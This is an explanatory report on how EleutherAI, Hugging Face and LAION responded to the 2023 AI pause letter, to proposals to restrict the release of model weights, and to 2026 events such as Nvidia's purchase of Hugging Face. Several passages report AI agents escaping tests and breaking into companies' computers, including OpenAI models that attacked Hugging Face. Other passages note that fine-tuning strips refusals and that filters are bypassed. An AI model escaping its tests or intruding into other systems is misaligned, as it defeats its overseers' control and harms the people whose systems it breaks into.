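# Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other open-source AI developers on pauses and the release of model weights

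## Who are the open-model developers, and what would be halted?

Open-model developers are companies, non-profits and volunteer groups that build or distribute artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download and run. The best known include EleutherAI, a research group that volunteers started in 2020; Hugging Face, a company whose website stores millions of models; and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data. Firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep their main models on servers they control and sell access to them.

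In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Since then, officials and researchers have also proposed limits on which models developers may publish. Open-model developers have responded to both kinds of proposal, but they disagree with one another. Staff at the same organisation sometimes disagree in public, and its official position is often narrower than the views its best-known members express personally.

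### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, so they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights, a fairly short program that describes how they fit together, and enough chips can run the model. They can also alter it through further training, known as fine-tuning, which costs far less than the original run and can add an ability or remove the refusals that the developer put in.

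An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study how it was made and, with enough chips, rebuild it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. In conversation, people use the first two terms interchangeably. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, praised China's "open-source models" in the interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), although Chinese developers generally publish the weights but not the training data.

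The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, suspend an account, repair a fault or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these powers. Downloaded copies still work after the original file is deleted, and they run without any connection to the developer, who cannot count them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires finding the offender. Size is not much of an obstacle to copying either. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a model of that size takes up 350 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted them publicly about a week later.

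Running a large model is harder than storing it because the chips are expensive, so a copy of the weights is of little use by itself. Still, publishing weights is irreversible, while a developer that withholds them can publish them later.

### A pause, a release restriction and a duty on hosts

People who talk of halting open AI may mean any of three measures, which would bind different people.

A pause is a voluntary or legal halt to training models above some level of capability or compute (chips and chip time). It takes effect before those models' weights exist and applies to both open and closed developers. Models already in use stay in use. If the threshold is set near the level of the most capable models at the time, a small research group could keep training and publishing its own models much as before.

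A release restriction forbids publishing some weights or sets conditions for publishing them, such as safety tests. The developer may still train the model and sell it as a service, so the burden falls almost entirely on those who want to publish. Industry has organised against this measure in particular. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter on the subject. Lichtenberg (2026) described it as a warning to Washington not to over-restrict open-weight models, as some had feared would happen to open-source software in the 1980s. Hugging Face signed alongside Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026).

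The third measure would require hosts, the platforms where people share and download models, to remove certain models. Removing a model from the largest host makes it harder to find and deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it still has a copy and can upload it elsewhere.

Actual proposals do not always fit these categories. Axios reported a growing campaign in Washington, backed by Trump officials and American laboratories, to shut Chinese open models out of the United States. American law cannot easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights, so a ban would have to restrict American users, and probably American hosts too. Someone can also consistently support one measure and oppose another. They might want a pause at the frontier and still publish small models for research, or accept the removal of a particular model but oppose any general rule on publication.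 Much of the dispute about open source and the pause arises because people treat an argument against one measure as an argument against all of them.

### The organisations and what they do now

Volunteers started EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service, to reproduce GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not published. Using donated compute, they released the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and then a series of models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. EleutherAI is now a non-profit research institute that studies how models work internally and publishes datasets and tools for testing them.

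LAION, founded in 2021, became known for LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to images with their captions. Parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION still publishes open datasets and models. A rule about weights would apply to only part of its work, since its most influential product is data.

Hugging Face mainly hosts models and datasets, though it has also helped train models, notably BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022. Three French entrepreneurs in New York founded the company in 2016, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (2026). Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) reports more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. The company also maintains Transformers, a software library that developers commonly use to load and run open models. Eric Hartford, who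 created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that this library makes Hugging Face "the gatekeeper for model releases".

### Hugging Face's interests and the sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face makes money from the use of open models by selling paid accounts and computing services, mainly to businesses. More than 200,000 companies use the platform. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the purchase price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million. The people who upload models receive none of this income, and Hartford has complained about this. A rule that kept popular models off the site would hurt the business directly.

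Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of that is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is stock to keep employees from leaving, according to Le Monde Informatique. Nvidia had taken part in a funding round in 2023, but the Financial Times reported that Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from it in 2025 because the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, would not confirm that offer when he explained the sale to Forlini and other reporters. He said that "the planets aligned" over the summer. According to Huang, it was Delangue who approached Nvidia.

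The sale is not complete, and Nvidia expects to close it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department is asking whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report quoted in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The concentration that worries competition officials would also make a duty on hosts somewhat effective, because a government that wanted a model out of general circulation would know which company to contact first.

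Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models "from every model builder" and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. These pledges concern competition and don't address what the platform would do if a law required it to remove models. In November 2026, Nvidia announced Huang's resignation as chief executive and board member. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever. On 13 November, the day after the resignation became official, Le Monde Informatique still described the purchase as pending.

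Nvidia has its own reasons to want open models to spread. Its biggest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, are designing their own chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia supports these models to avoid depending on a few such buyers. Companies that run their own copies of a model each need chips, so open models can bring Nvidia more customers. Nvidia has also named government restrictions on open-source AI and on Chinese models as a risk to its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

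Hugging Face's arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them against evidence from people with less at stake. The same caution applies to the other side, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that compete with free ones. Hugging Face also made most of its statements about pauses and releases before the sale, though Nvidia was already an investor for part of that time.

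### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI had no such product to protect when it explained why it published weights in its 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The group was still trying to match GPT-3 at the time. It called AI safety one of the most important problems of the day, perhaps the most important, and accepted that any release involves a trade-off. But it was "quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm, and gave three reasons.

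The first argument is about research. EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be a scaled-up version of the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with no new scientific idea. If so, researchers could learn about the dangerous system in advance by studying smaller models of the same design. These models would still need to be large, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, appear only at scale. Researchers would also need the weights, because interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model, is hardly possible through a service that returns only text. The work seemed safe enough for the time being, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed.

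This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access, because a developer could share weights with selected laboratories under contract. Such contracts tend to leave out researchers with few resources, whom EleutherAI wanted to help, but the case for full publication depends mostly on EleutherAI's second reason.

EleutherAI estimated that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple the method was. Scaling laws, under which models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute, meant that anyone with money could follow. OpenAI itself had expected a lead of about six months at best. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects, including Google's Switch Transformer, Huawei's PanGu-α and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0, and added that if volunteers with donated compute could build such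 a model, just about anyone could. It also argued that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the damage. If those actors can train a model themselves, withholding the weights stops only people who would have done little harm anyway.

Neither 99% figure rests on a measurement, and some of the supporting examples are weak. Two of the six projects, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so they show that several companies were pursuing similar models but not that the paper prompted them to. The volunteers' own models were well short of GPT-3's size. The claim about dangerous actors matters most, and it holds only if the worst of them are also well funded. A lone attacker with little money can read a paper but may be unable to pay for a training run that costs several million dollars. With published weights, he doesn't need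 to. Later writers discuss this as marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Whether control has proved as futile as EleutherAI expected depends on what has happened since 2021.

EleutherAI's third reason concerns disinformation, the misuse that people feared most from GPT-3. It argued that language models were only the latest tool for attacking a society's shared sense of what is true, and that the weakness would remain without them. It wrote, "Security through obscurity is not security." It suspected that companies were putting models behind paid interfaces for show, since this costs them almost nothing and lets them claim a contribution to safety while troll farms and recommendation algorithms carry on. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody banned for making fake pictures easy to produce.

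The slogan comes from computer security, where it warns against relying on the secrecy of a lock's design. A language model used for propaganda is closer to a burglar's tool than to a lock, and keeping such a tool scarce can delay harm even if it doesn't prevent it. The Photoshop comparison also works best for fakes, which the public can learn to distrust. It applies less well to help with cyberattacks or weapons, because public wariness doesn't protect against those.

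The essay says EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3 and over 500 times that of the largest model on EleutherAI's own list. The essay gives no threshold between those sizes, but its principle is to release models that resemble those the world has already lived with and to withhold those unlike anything seen before. That policy suits a group that trails the frontier, and it would give little support to a developer who wanted to publish the most capable model in existence.

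EleutherAI added that the essay did not cover everything its members believed. In 2022 several members, including the co-founder Connor Leahy, started Conjecture, an AI alignment research company that by default would not publish its models. To correct the record, the founders said that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and had always tried to weigh the benefits of each publication against its costs. They said it would continue its open-source work. They still thought that access to weights helped safety research more than it hastened the arrival of dangerous AI, which implies that it might hasten it somewhat. A year later Leahy signed the letter that called for a pause.

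## What did they say about pausing AI development?

The letter that Leahy signed came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A week later it was in the news worldwide. It had over 1,100 signatures by then, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023).

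### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It did not ask for a pause in AI development in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for regulators to track large pools of compute, for developers to be liable for harm, and for watermarking systems to help trace leaked models.

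The proposed pause would not have stopped anyone from publishing an existing model or training a new one weaker than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, described the target as "a very small pool of actors". EleutherAI's largest model was far below the GPT-4 threshold. As written, the pause would therefore not have restricted the work of the open developers who objected to it.

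But the threshold was vague. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a fixed amount. That rule is workable, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated the threshold.

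### Would a slowdown have driven research into secrecy?

LAION published its own petition on 29 March. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". They predicted that companies and states would keep making advances "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems for dangers. On this view, a slowdown would harm safety as well as progress.

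They proposed a publicly funded research centre instead, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would have at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models. These alone would have cost about $3 billion, since one of Nvidia's best chips cost roughly $30,000 at the time. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and other willing countries would set up the centre, and democratically elected institutions would oversee it. The centre would release its models as open source and share the training data with researchers, so that universities, governments and small firms could stop depending on a few large corporations.

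LAION's plan included safety laboratories with security levels like those in biology, where recognised experts would carry out high-risk work under public regulation. The findings would be public, but access to the work would evidently be restricted, so LAION was not asking for everything to be open. This resembles EleutherAI's refusal to publish a model of unprecedented size, and neither group specified where the danger begins.

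The part of its prediction about public researchers fits the letter badly. They were not training anything larger than GPT-4, so a limit at that level would not have stopped their work. The main public project the limit could have blocked was the one LAION was proposing, since a centre with 100,000 accelerators could have trained a bigger model than GPT-4.

A more serious worry is that companies and states would keep making progress in secret. A laboratory that keeps training while its rivals stop gains ground on them, so a pause without checks rewards cheating. The Future of Life Institute thought that the leading companies would like a pause but kept going partly because of competition, and that a joint public commitment would ease this pressure. It also argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments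 with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because many of those biologists relied on public grants and their funders could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies raise their own money. The point about catching up also depends on the pause being short, but the letter set six months as a minimum, and the institute conceded that the regulation it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer". A secret programme would have time to matter over several years. A lasting pause would need someone to inspect data centres, which is presumably why the signatories asked for compute to be tracked.

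No pause took place. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found AI work "still charging ahead". LAION's prediction of what would follow a slowdown therefore went untested. But leading companies have kept building their best models in secret even without a pause, and Delangue of Hugging Face complained about this in 2026. Their secrecy is therefore poor evidence against pausing, although a pause might have made it worse.

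### Present harms and imagined minds

Researchers at Hugging Face had a different objection. Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist and the company's climate lead, told the magazine Motherboard, as quoted by the blog Birchtree, that the letter was "essentially misdirection". She thought it drew attention to hypothetical powers of language models and offered a vague and ineffective remedy. She wanted lawmakers to address existing harms instead, for example by making developers disclose more about their training data and their models' capabilities, or regulating where and when people can use the models.

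The first work the letter cited was a 2021 paper Mitchell had co-written, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* She told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

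On 31 March, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint response. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and said they had proposed some of them in 2021. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their objection that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. In an extract that Axbom (2023) posted, they said they were not surprised that such a letter came from a "longtermist organization". Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is a moral priority, and the four critics associated the institute with visions of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* with a summary that attributes the harms of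 AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. The summary says regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The two camps were closer on policy than their language suggests. The signatories had asked for audits and legal liability as well as a pause. The Future of Life Institute replied that concern about future systems did not rule out concern about present ones, and it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that need attention. Axios credited the letter with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable, which is evidence that it changed what people talked about, but not that it drew attention away from present harms.

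They disagreed about whether a system more powerful than GPT-4 would be dangerous in a new way. If it would only produce more bias and more false text, rules on disclosure and use would cover it and a pause would achieve little. Knowing what was in its training data would help much less if the system could act against its developer's wishes. Critics could fairly call that second possibility imaginary in 2023, but not by 2026, when AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself) had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' computers. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, and they support Mitchell's view in one respect, since companies built the agents and ran the tests.

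### Who signed, and who spoke for whom

Two people with backgrounds in open development did sign. Leahy signed as chief executive of Conjecture, and his signature is best read as coming from someone who had already left open development. He ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

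Emad Mostaque's signature is more surprising, because he was chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight Stable Diffusion. He was publishing powerful models while calling for a halt to more powerful ones. These positions were consistent, because the pause would have stopped the next language model from OpenAI or Google without affecting Stable Diffusion. It would also have held back much larger competitors, so he had a commercial reason to support it as well as a principled one. His signature doesn't prove full agreement, since the institute acknowledged that some signatories had hedged and said it didn't expect them to agree with it completely.

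LAION's petition was an official position, but Luccioni and Mitchell were speaking for themselves rather than for Hugging Face, their employer. Neither Delangue nor Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI's research, is known to have commented on the letter itself, and their silence is not evidence of a view either way. Three months after the letter, Delangue (2023) told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that Hugging Face's mission was to "democratize good machine learning". Someone who argues for wider access to AI could still favour or oppose a pause at the frontier.

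### A limit on autonomy

Two years later, the Hugging Face researchers who had rejected the pause proposed a different limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Luccioni and their colleagues Avijit Ghosh and Giada Pistilli sorted AI systems by how much control people give them. At the lowest level, a model only processes text and doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses between steps, uses other software, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code outside any limits people have set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that the risks to people grow with each level, and that nobody should build systems at the highest one.

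The 2023 pause would have restricted training regardless of how people later used the models, whereas a limit on autonomy applies to the software around a model. It could therefore rule out a dangerous use of a small model and allow a cautious use of a very large one. It also avoids Mitchell's complaint about the letter, because it is easier to establish whether a program may run its own code without constraint than whether one model is "more powerful" than another. But it could be harder to enforce, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, while anyone with a capable open-weight model can connect it to a computer and let it act.

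The paper presents the views of four Hugging Face employees, and the company's products partly conflict with them. Shortly before the paper appeared, Hugging Face released smolagents, a software library for building agents that act by writing and running code. Users can confine these agents to a sealed-off environment, so the agents need not have the full autonomy that the paper rejects. But the library makes agents easier to build, and each user decides how tightly to restrict them.

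### Delangue on extinction and the power of a few companies

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to investigate and contain the intrusion. Delangue concluded that open models should be more widely available. At the UN Security Council in September he argued that closed models had failed to defend his company and that the danger lies in asymmetry, according to Goodtech's *Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie* (2026). The incident is useful evidence about who should have access to models, but less useful for deciding whether to pause. The attacking agents came from a frontier developer, and a halt to frontier training is meant to prevent such agents from becoming more capable.

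Delangue had already called the concentration of power the biggest risk from AI in June. He returned to the point on 5 November at a WIRED event in Miami, where he put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at "close to zero". According to Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026), he said many other things could destroy the world. He thought it quite possible that a few companies would end up controlling most AI, because they accumulate the talent, compute and capabilities. According to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026), he believes the main danger comes from a small number of developers working behind closed doors, and that the remedy is to let many more people build, inspect and improve models in public.

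His case about concentration is much better than his case about extinction. The costs of chips and staff do favour large companies. But whether other things might destroy the world has no bearing on how likely AI is to do so, and a company can be dangerous both because it is powerful and because it loses control of what it builds. His warning about concentration is also complicated by his own position, since he was selling Hugging Face to Nvidia. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, saw that purchase as a step towards Nvidia dominating software as well.

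Fear of concentration could also be a reason either for or against a pause. A halt to frontier training would restrict the companies that worry Delangue, and might give smaller developers time to narrow the gap. But if it ended with a costly licensing system, the leading companies could afford the licence and their challengers might not. Delangue seems to have had this in mind when he discussed official scrutiny of Anthropic's Mythos model. He said it was "fair for the US government to at least try to get more transparency", but warned against placing the same burdens on start-ups and universities. He also said that being called "too dangerous" can be good marketing. At the WIRED event, he asked for the law to treat break-ins by AI agents as crimes, even when the agents have escaped from a test, so that someone is always accountable. Hugging Face nevertheless chose not to sue OpenAI or report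 it to the authorities.

### The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had fears similar to Delangue's, but they wanted to stop the Big Tech companies, while he wanted those companies to have more competitors. On 3 September 2026, the day Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face, they announced a bill that goes much further than the 2023 letter. In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders said that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. The sponsors cited recent cases in which AI had broken into other companies' systems, and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not acted on their promises to halt if their models outpaced their safeguards.

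According to Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would last however long that took, whereas the 2023 letter named a minimum period. Individuals who broke or evaded the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

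The definition of superintelligence may be the most important part for open developers. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also one that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The developer of an open-weight model could release one that performs below that level and still have to consider whether other people might modify it to reach that level. A closed developer would find this easier to address because it controls who may fine-tune its model.

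Hugging Face has made no widely reported statement on the bill. Delangue's comments on Mythos suggest a likely disagreement over its scope, since Sanders and Casar do not define "advanced" AI development in their summary or mention an exemption for start-ups and universities.

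## Should the release of weights be restricted?

A restriction on publishing weights would apply directly to EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and they have responded to that idea in more detail than to the 2023 pause, which would not have covered their own models. In 2021, EleutherAI argued for release largely on the grounds that other developers would soon build the same models. Later statements rely more on the value of outside inspection, the principle that only the harm a release adds should count, and defenders' need for models they control.

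### Outside scrutiny

In his 2023 testimony to Congress, Delangue argued that access to models and training data lets outsiders audit AI systems and reduce their risks. He said that researchers, auditors and democratic institutions often cannot access fully closed systems, and that these systems can hide illegal or harmful data. He gave the example of watermarking, which marks AI-written text so that software can detect it. Researchers at the University of Maryland did well-known work on watermarking using OPT, a language model whose weights Meta had released.

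He also cited a Stanford University study of how well developers complied with the European Union's draft AI Act. Many developers, including Anthropic, scored below 25%, while BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, scored above 75%. These scores are better evidence of openness than of safety, because many of the requirements concerned disclosure, which open projects practise almost by definition.

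Biderman went further in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, addressed to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held in late 2023. She argued that closed models are not safe and that their dangers are merely hidden. In her view, the filters on commercial models do more to make the models look safe than to make them safe, and users easily bypass the filters. She added that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test those limits.

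Much of her case depends on the release of training data as well as weights. Because EleutherAI publishes its training data, writers can check whether it includes their work, and researchers can separate what a model memorised from what it worked out. People who download an open-weight model without its data can do neither. Her argument therefore supports open-source models over both open-weight and closed ones.

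Inspection doesn't require that everyone have the weights either, as Hugging Face pointed out in 2024 in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was studying open weights. Hugging Face wanted a wide range of people to have access, particularly organisations with no ties to the developer. It said that gating could provide this. Under gating, an organisation, ideally an independent one, approves specific research projects and gives the weights only to those researchers. Gating would be slower than publication and would miss people whom nobody thought to approve, but it would deal with Biderman's complaint about suspended accounts if the developer did not control who was approved.

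When someone finds a flaw in an open model, its developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face replied that companies may hesitate to delete a closed model once a popular product depends on it, whereas a hosting platform can add warnings, restrict access or remove the model. Those steps would do more to protect careless users than to stop malicious ones.

### Marginal risk

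Hugging Face also told NTIA to weigh the risks of open models against those of systems without AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea of marginal risk. The paper considers only intentional misuse, and compares open models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Suppose a fraudster can send 1,000 convincing scam emails a day with the tools he already has, and 1,100 with a newly published model. The release adds 100 emails a day, even if the model writes all 1,100. If spam filters catch 90 of the additional emails, ten more reach inboxes each day than before.

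The 25 co-authors included Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, all writing in a personal capacity. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step method. An analyst specifies the threat, then examines the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

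Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons. Most of the studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk, but that doesn't show the risk is small. People who think a release should go ahead unless someone proves harm will be reassured, while those who worry about irreversible mistakes will see a reason to wait.

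Hugging Face was more specific, saying that publishing weights is riskier than offering the same model as a service only when an attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the service doesn't allow, the service can recognise malicious content automatically, and its safeguards withstand simple evasion. Its reasoning was that if a service can't detect misuse, or its users can easily talk the model out of refusing, publishing the weights removes little protection. As closed developers improve their safeguards, publishing a model of the same ability removes more protection.

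Another problem with marginal risk is that the baseline rises after each release. If a fraudster sends 1,000 scam emails a day and ten developers in turn publish models that each add 100, no single release looks serious, but the fraudster ends up sending 2,000. The definition also covers only intentional misuse, so it leaves out harm that models do without anyone asking for it.

### Do defenders need open models?

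On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face the week before. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI called "even more capable", and describes them as having gone rogue. Hugging Face's staff needed to examine the attackers' commands, but usage rules on other AI models blocked this work, so they used GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. The Record quoted Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker had been "bound by no usage policy".

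In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Delangue praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said the incident proved that safety would come from open collaboration, with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

He had identified a real weakness of closed models. Defenders handle the same material as attackers, and a filter that can't distinguish between the two groups blocks the people who follow the rules. Running a model locally also spared Hugging Face from sending evidence of the breach to another company. Kapoor and colleagues had noted this advantage for confidential data in general.

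But OpenAI found a remedy without publishing anything, by admitting Hugging Face to a "trusted access program" that lets approved users work with its frontier models without the restrictive filters. If closed developers approved defenders before an emergency, many would get the same help. But a small hospital or a volunteer software project might never be approved. The developer would also decide who counts as a defender, and in July that developer was OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack.

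The incident also counts somewhat against Biderman's earlier claim that safety filters are easily subverted, since these filters stopped Hugging Face's staff. A more determined attacker might have got round them, but closed safeguards evidently restricted some serious work by 2026. Comparing closed models with open weights therefore favours release less than it did in 2023.

The larger disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. On a podcast in August 2026, Biderman said she saw no reason to believe that, in cybersecurity, attackers would benefit more in the long run. She also said that giving defenders access increases security on average, according to Buteau's collection of her remarks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks it is at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more. His main example is biology, where he fears that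 a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

Both could be right, because a software company can fix millions of machines in days, while a vaccine needs trials and factories. Biderman's claim was about cybersecurity and gives little reassurance about biology. Even on cybersecurity, some supporters of open models have become less certain. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he and his co-host Florian Brand wanted to discuss that October whether they had been wrong about the cyber risks of open-weight models.

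### The case for testing before release

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that release is irreversible and that dangerous abilities may go undetected. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used the wrong prompt or too little fine-tuning. Someone with better methods could succeed a year later, when it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

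This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate of risk made on the day of release. Applied strictly, it would forbid publishing any model, since no test can rule out every ability. It applies most strongly to models near the frontier and least to those that resemble models the public has used for years. EleutherAI made roughly this distinction in 2021.

Anthropic took a narrower position in a statement by Amodei on 27 July 2026. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he considered open weights potentially riskier than closed ones, because developers lose control of them.

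Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and said that testing would have to include China to be effective. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published a month earlier, had also proposed outside evaluators and continuing disclosure of risks and incidents.

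The same test would affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can monitor customers more closely, limit sensitive uses to approved people and still sell the service. An open developer can't apply those measures once it releases the weights, so it would have to remove the tested ability first or keep the model private. Amodei's statement doesn't specify what should follow a failed test. Near the frontier, a duty to test could easily become a restriction on release. That would be justified if tests showed that open weights added risk, but unfair if they added none.

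Both sides have a financial interest in the debate. Critics say that Hugging Face has a commercial reason to play down risk. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed laboratories stand to gain from more scrutiny of open models. In the same article, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought Anthropic's position defensible in principle but pointed out that the company is well capitalised. Anthropic can afford tests that a smaller rival might not be able to.

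In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi accepts that the safety reasons for keeping models closed are valid, although he describes open models as a lifeline for academic research, including his own. His view is more informative because he is arguing against his own interests. He writes that the safeguards on closed models are not foolproof, but that locking a pistol in a cabinet is still different from leaving it on the table. He also sees value in having a liable company to turn to, as Hugging Face did, when a model breaks into a system.

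### Limits that open developers accept

Biderman made a concession of this kind in June 2026, acknowledging that closed models are safer when it comes to preventing the generation of child abuse imagery. In a 2025 paper with Kamachee, Casper and others, she had already concluded that a small number of models had enabled most AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery, including imagery of children. The developers of these models had trained them on web data containing pornography, published the weights and added too few safeguards.

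The marginal-risk test counts against releasing these image generators, because they made realistic abuse images far easier to produce than before. But the developers also chose the training data. Leaving out pornography would have made the published models less dangerous, although fine-tuning can teach an image generator things that its original data lacked.

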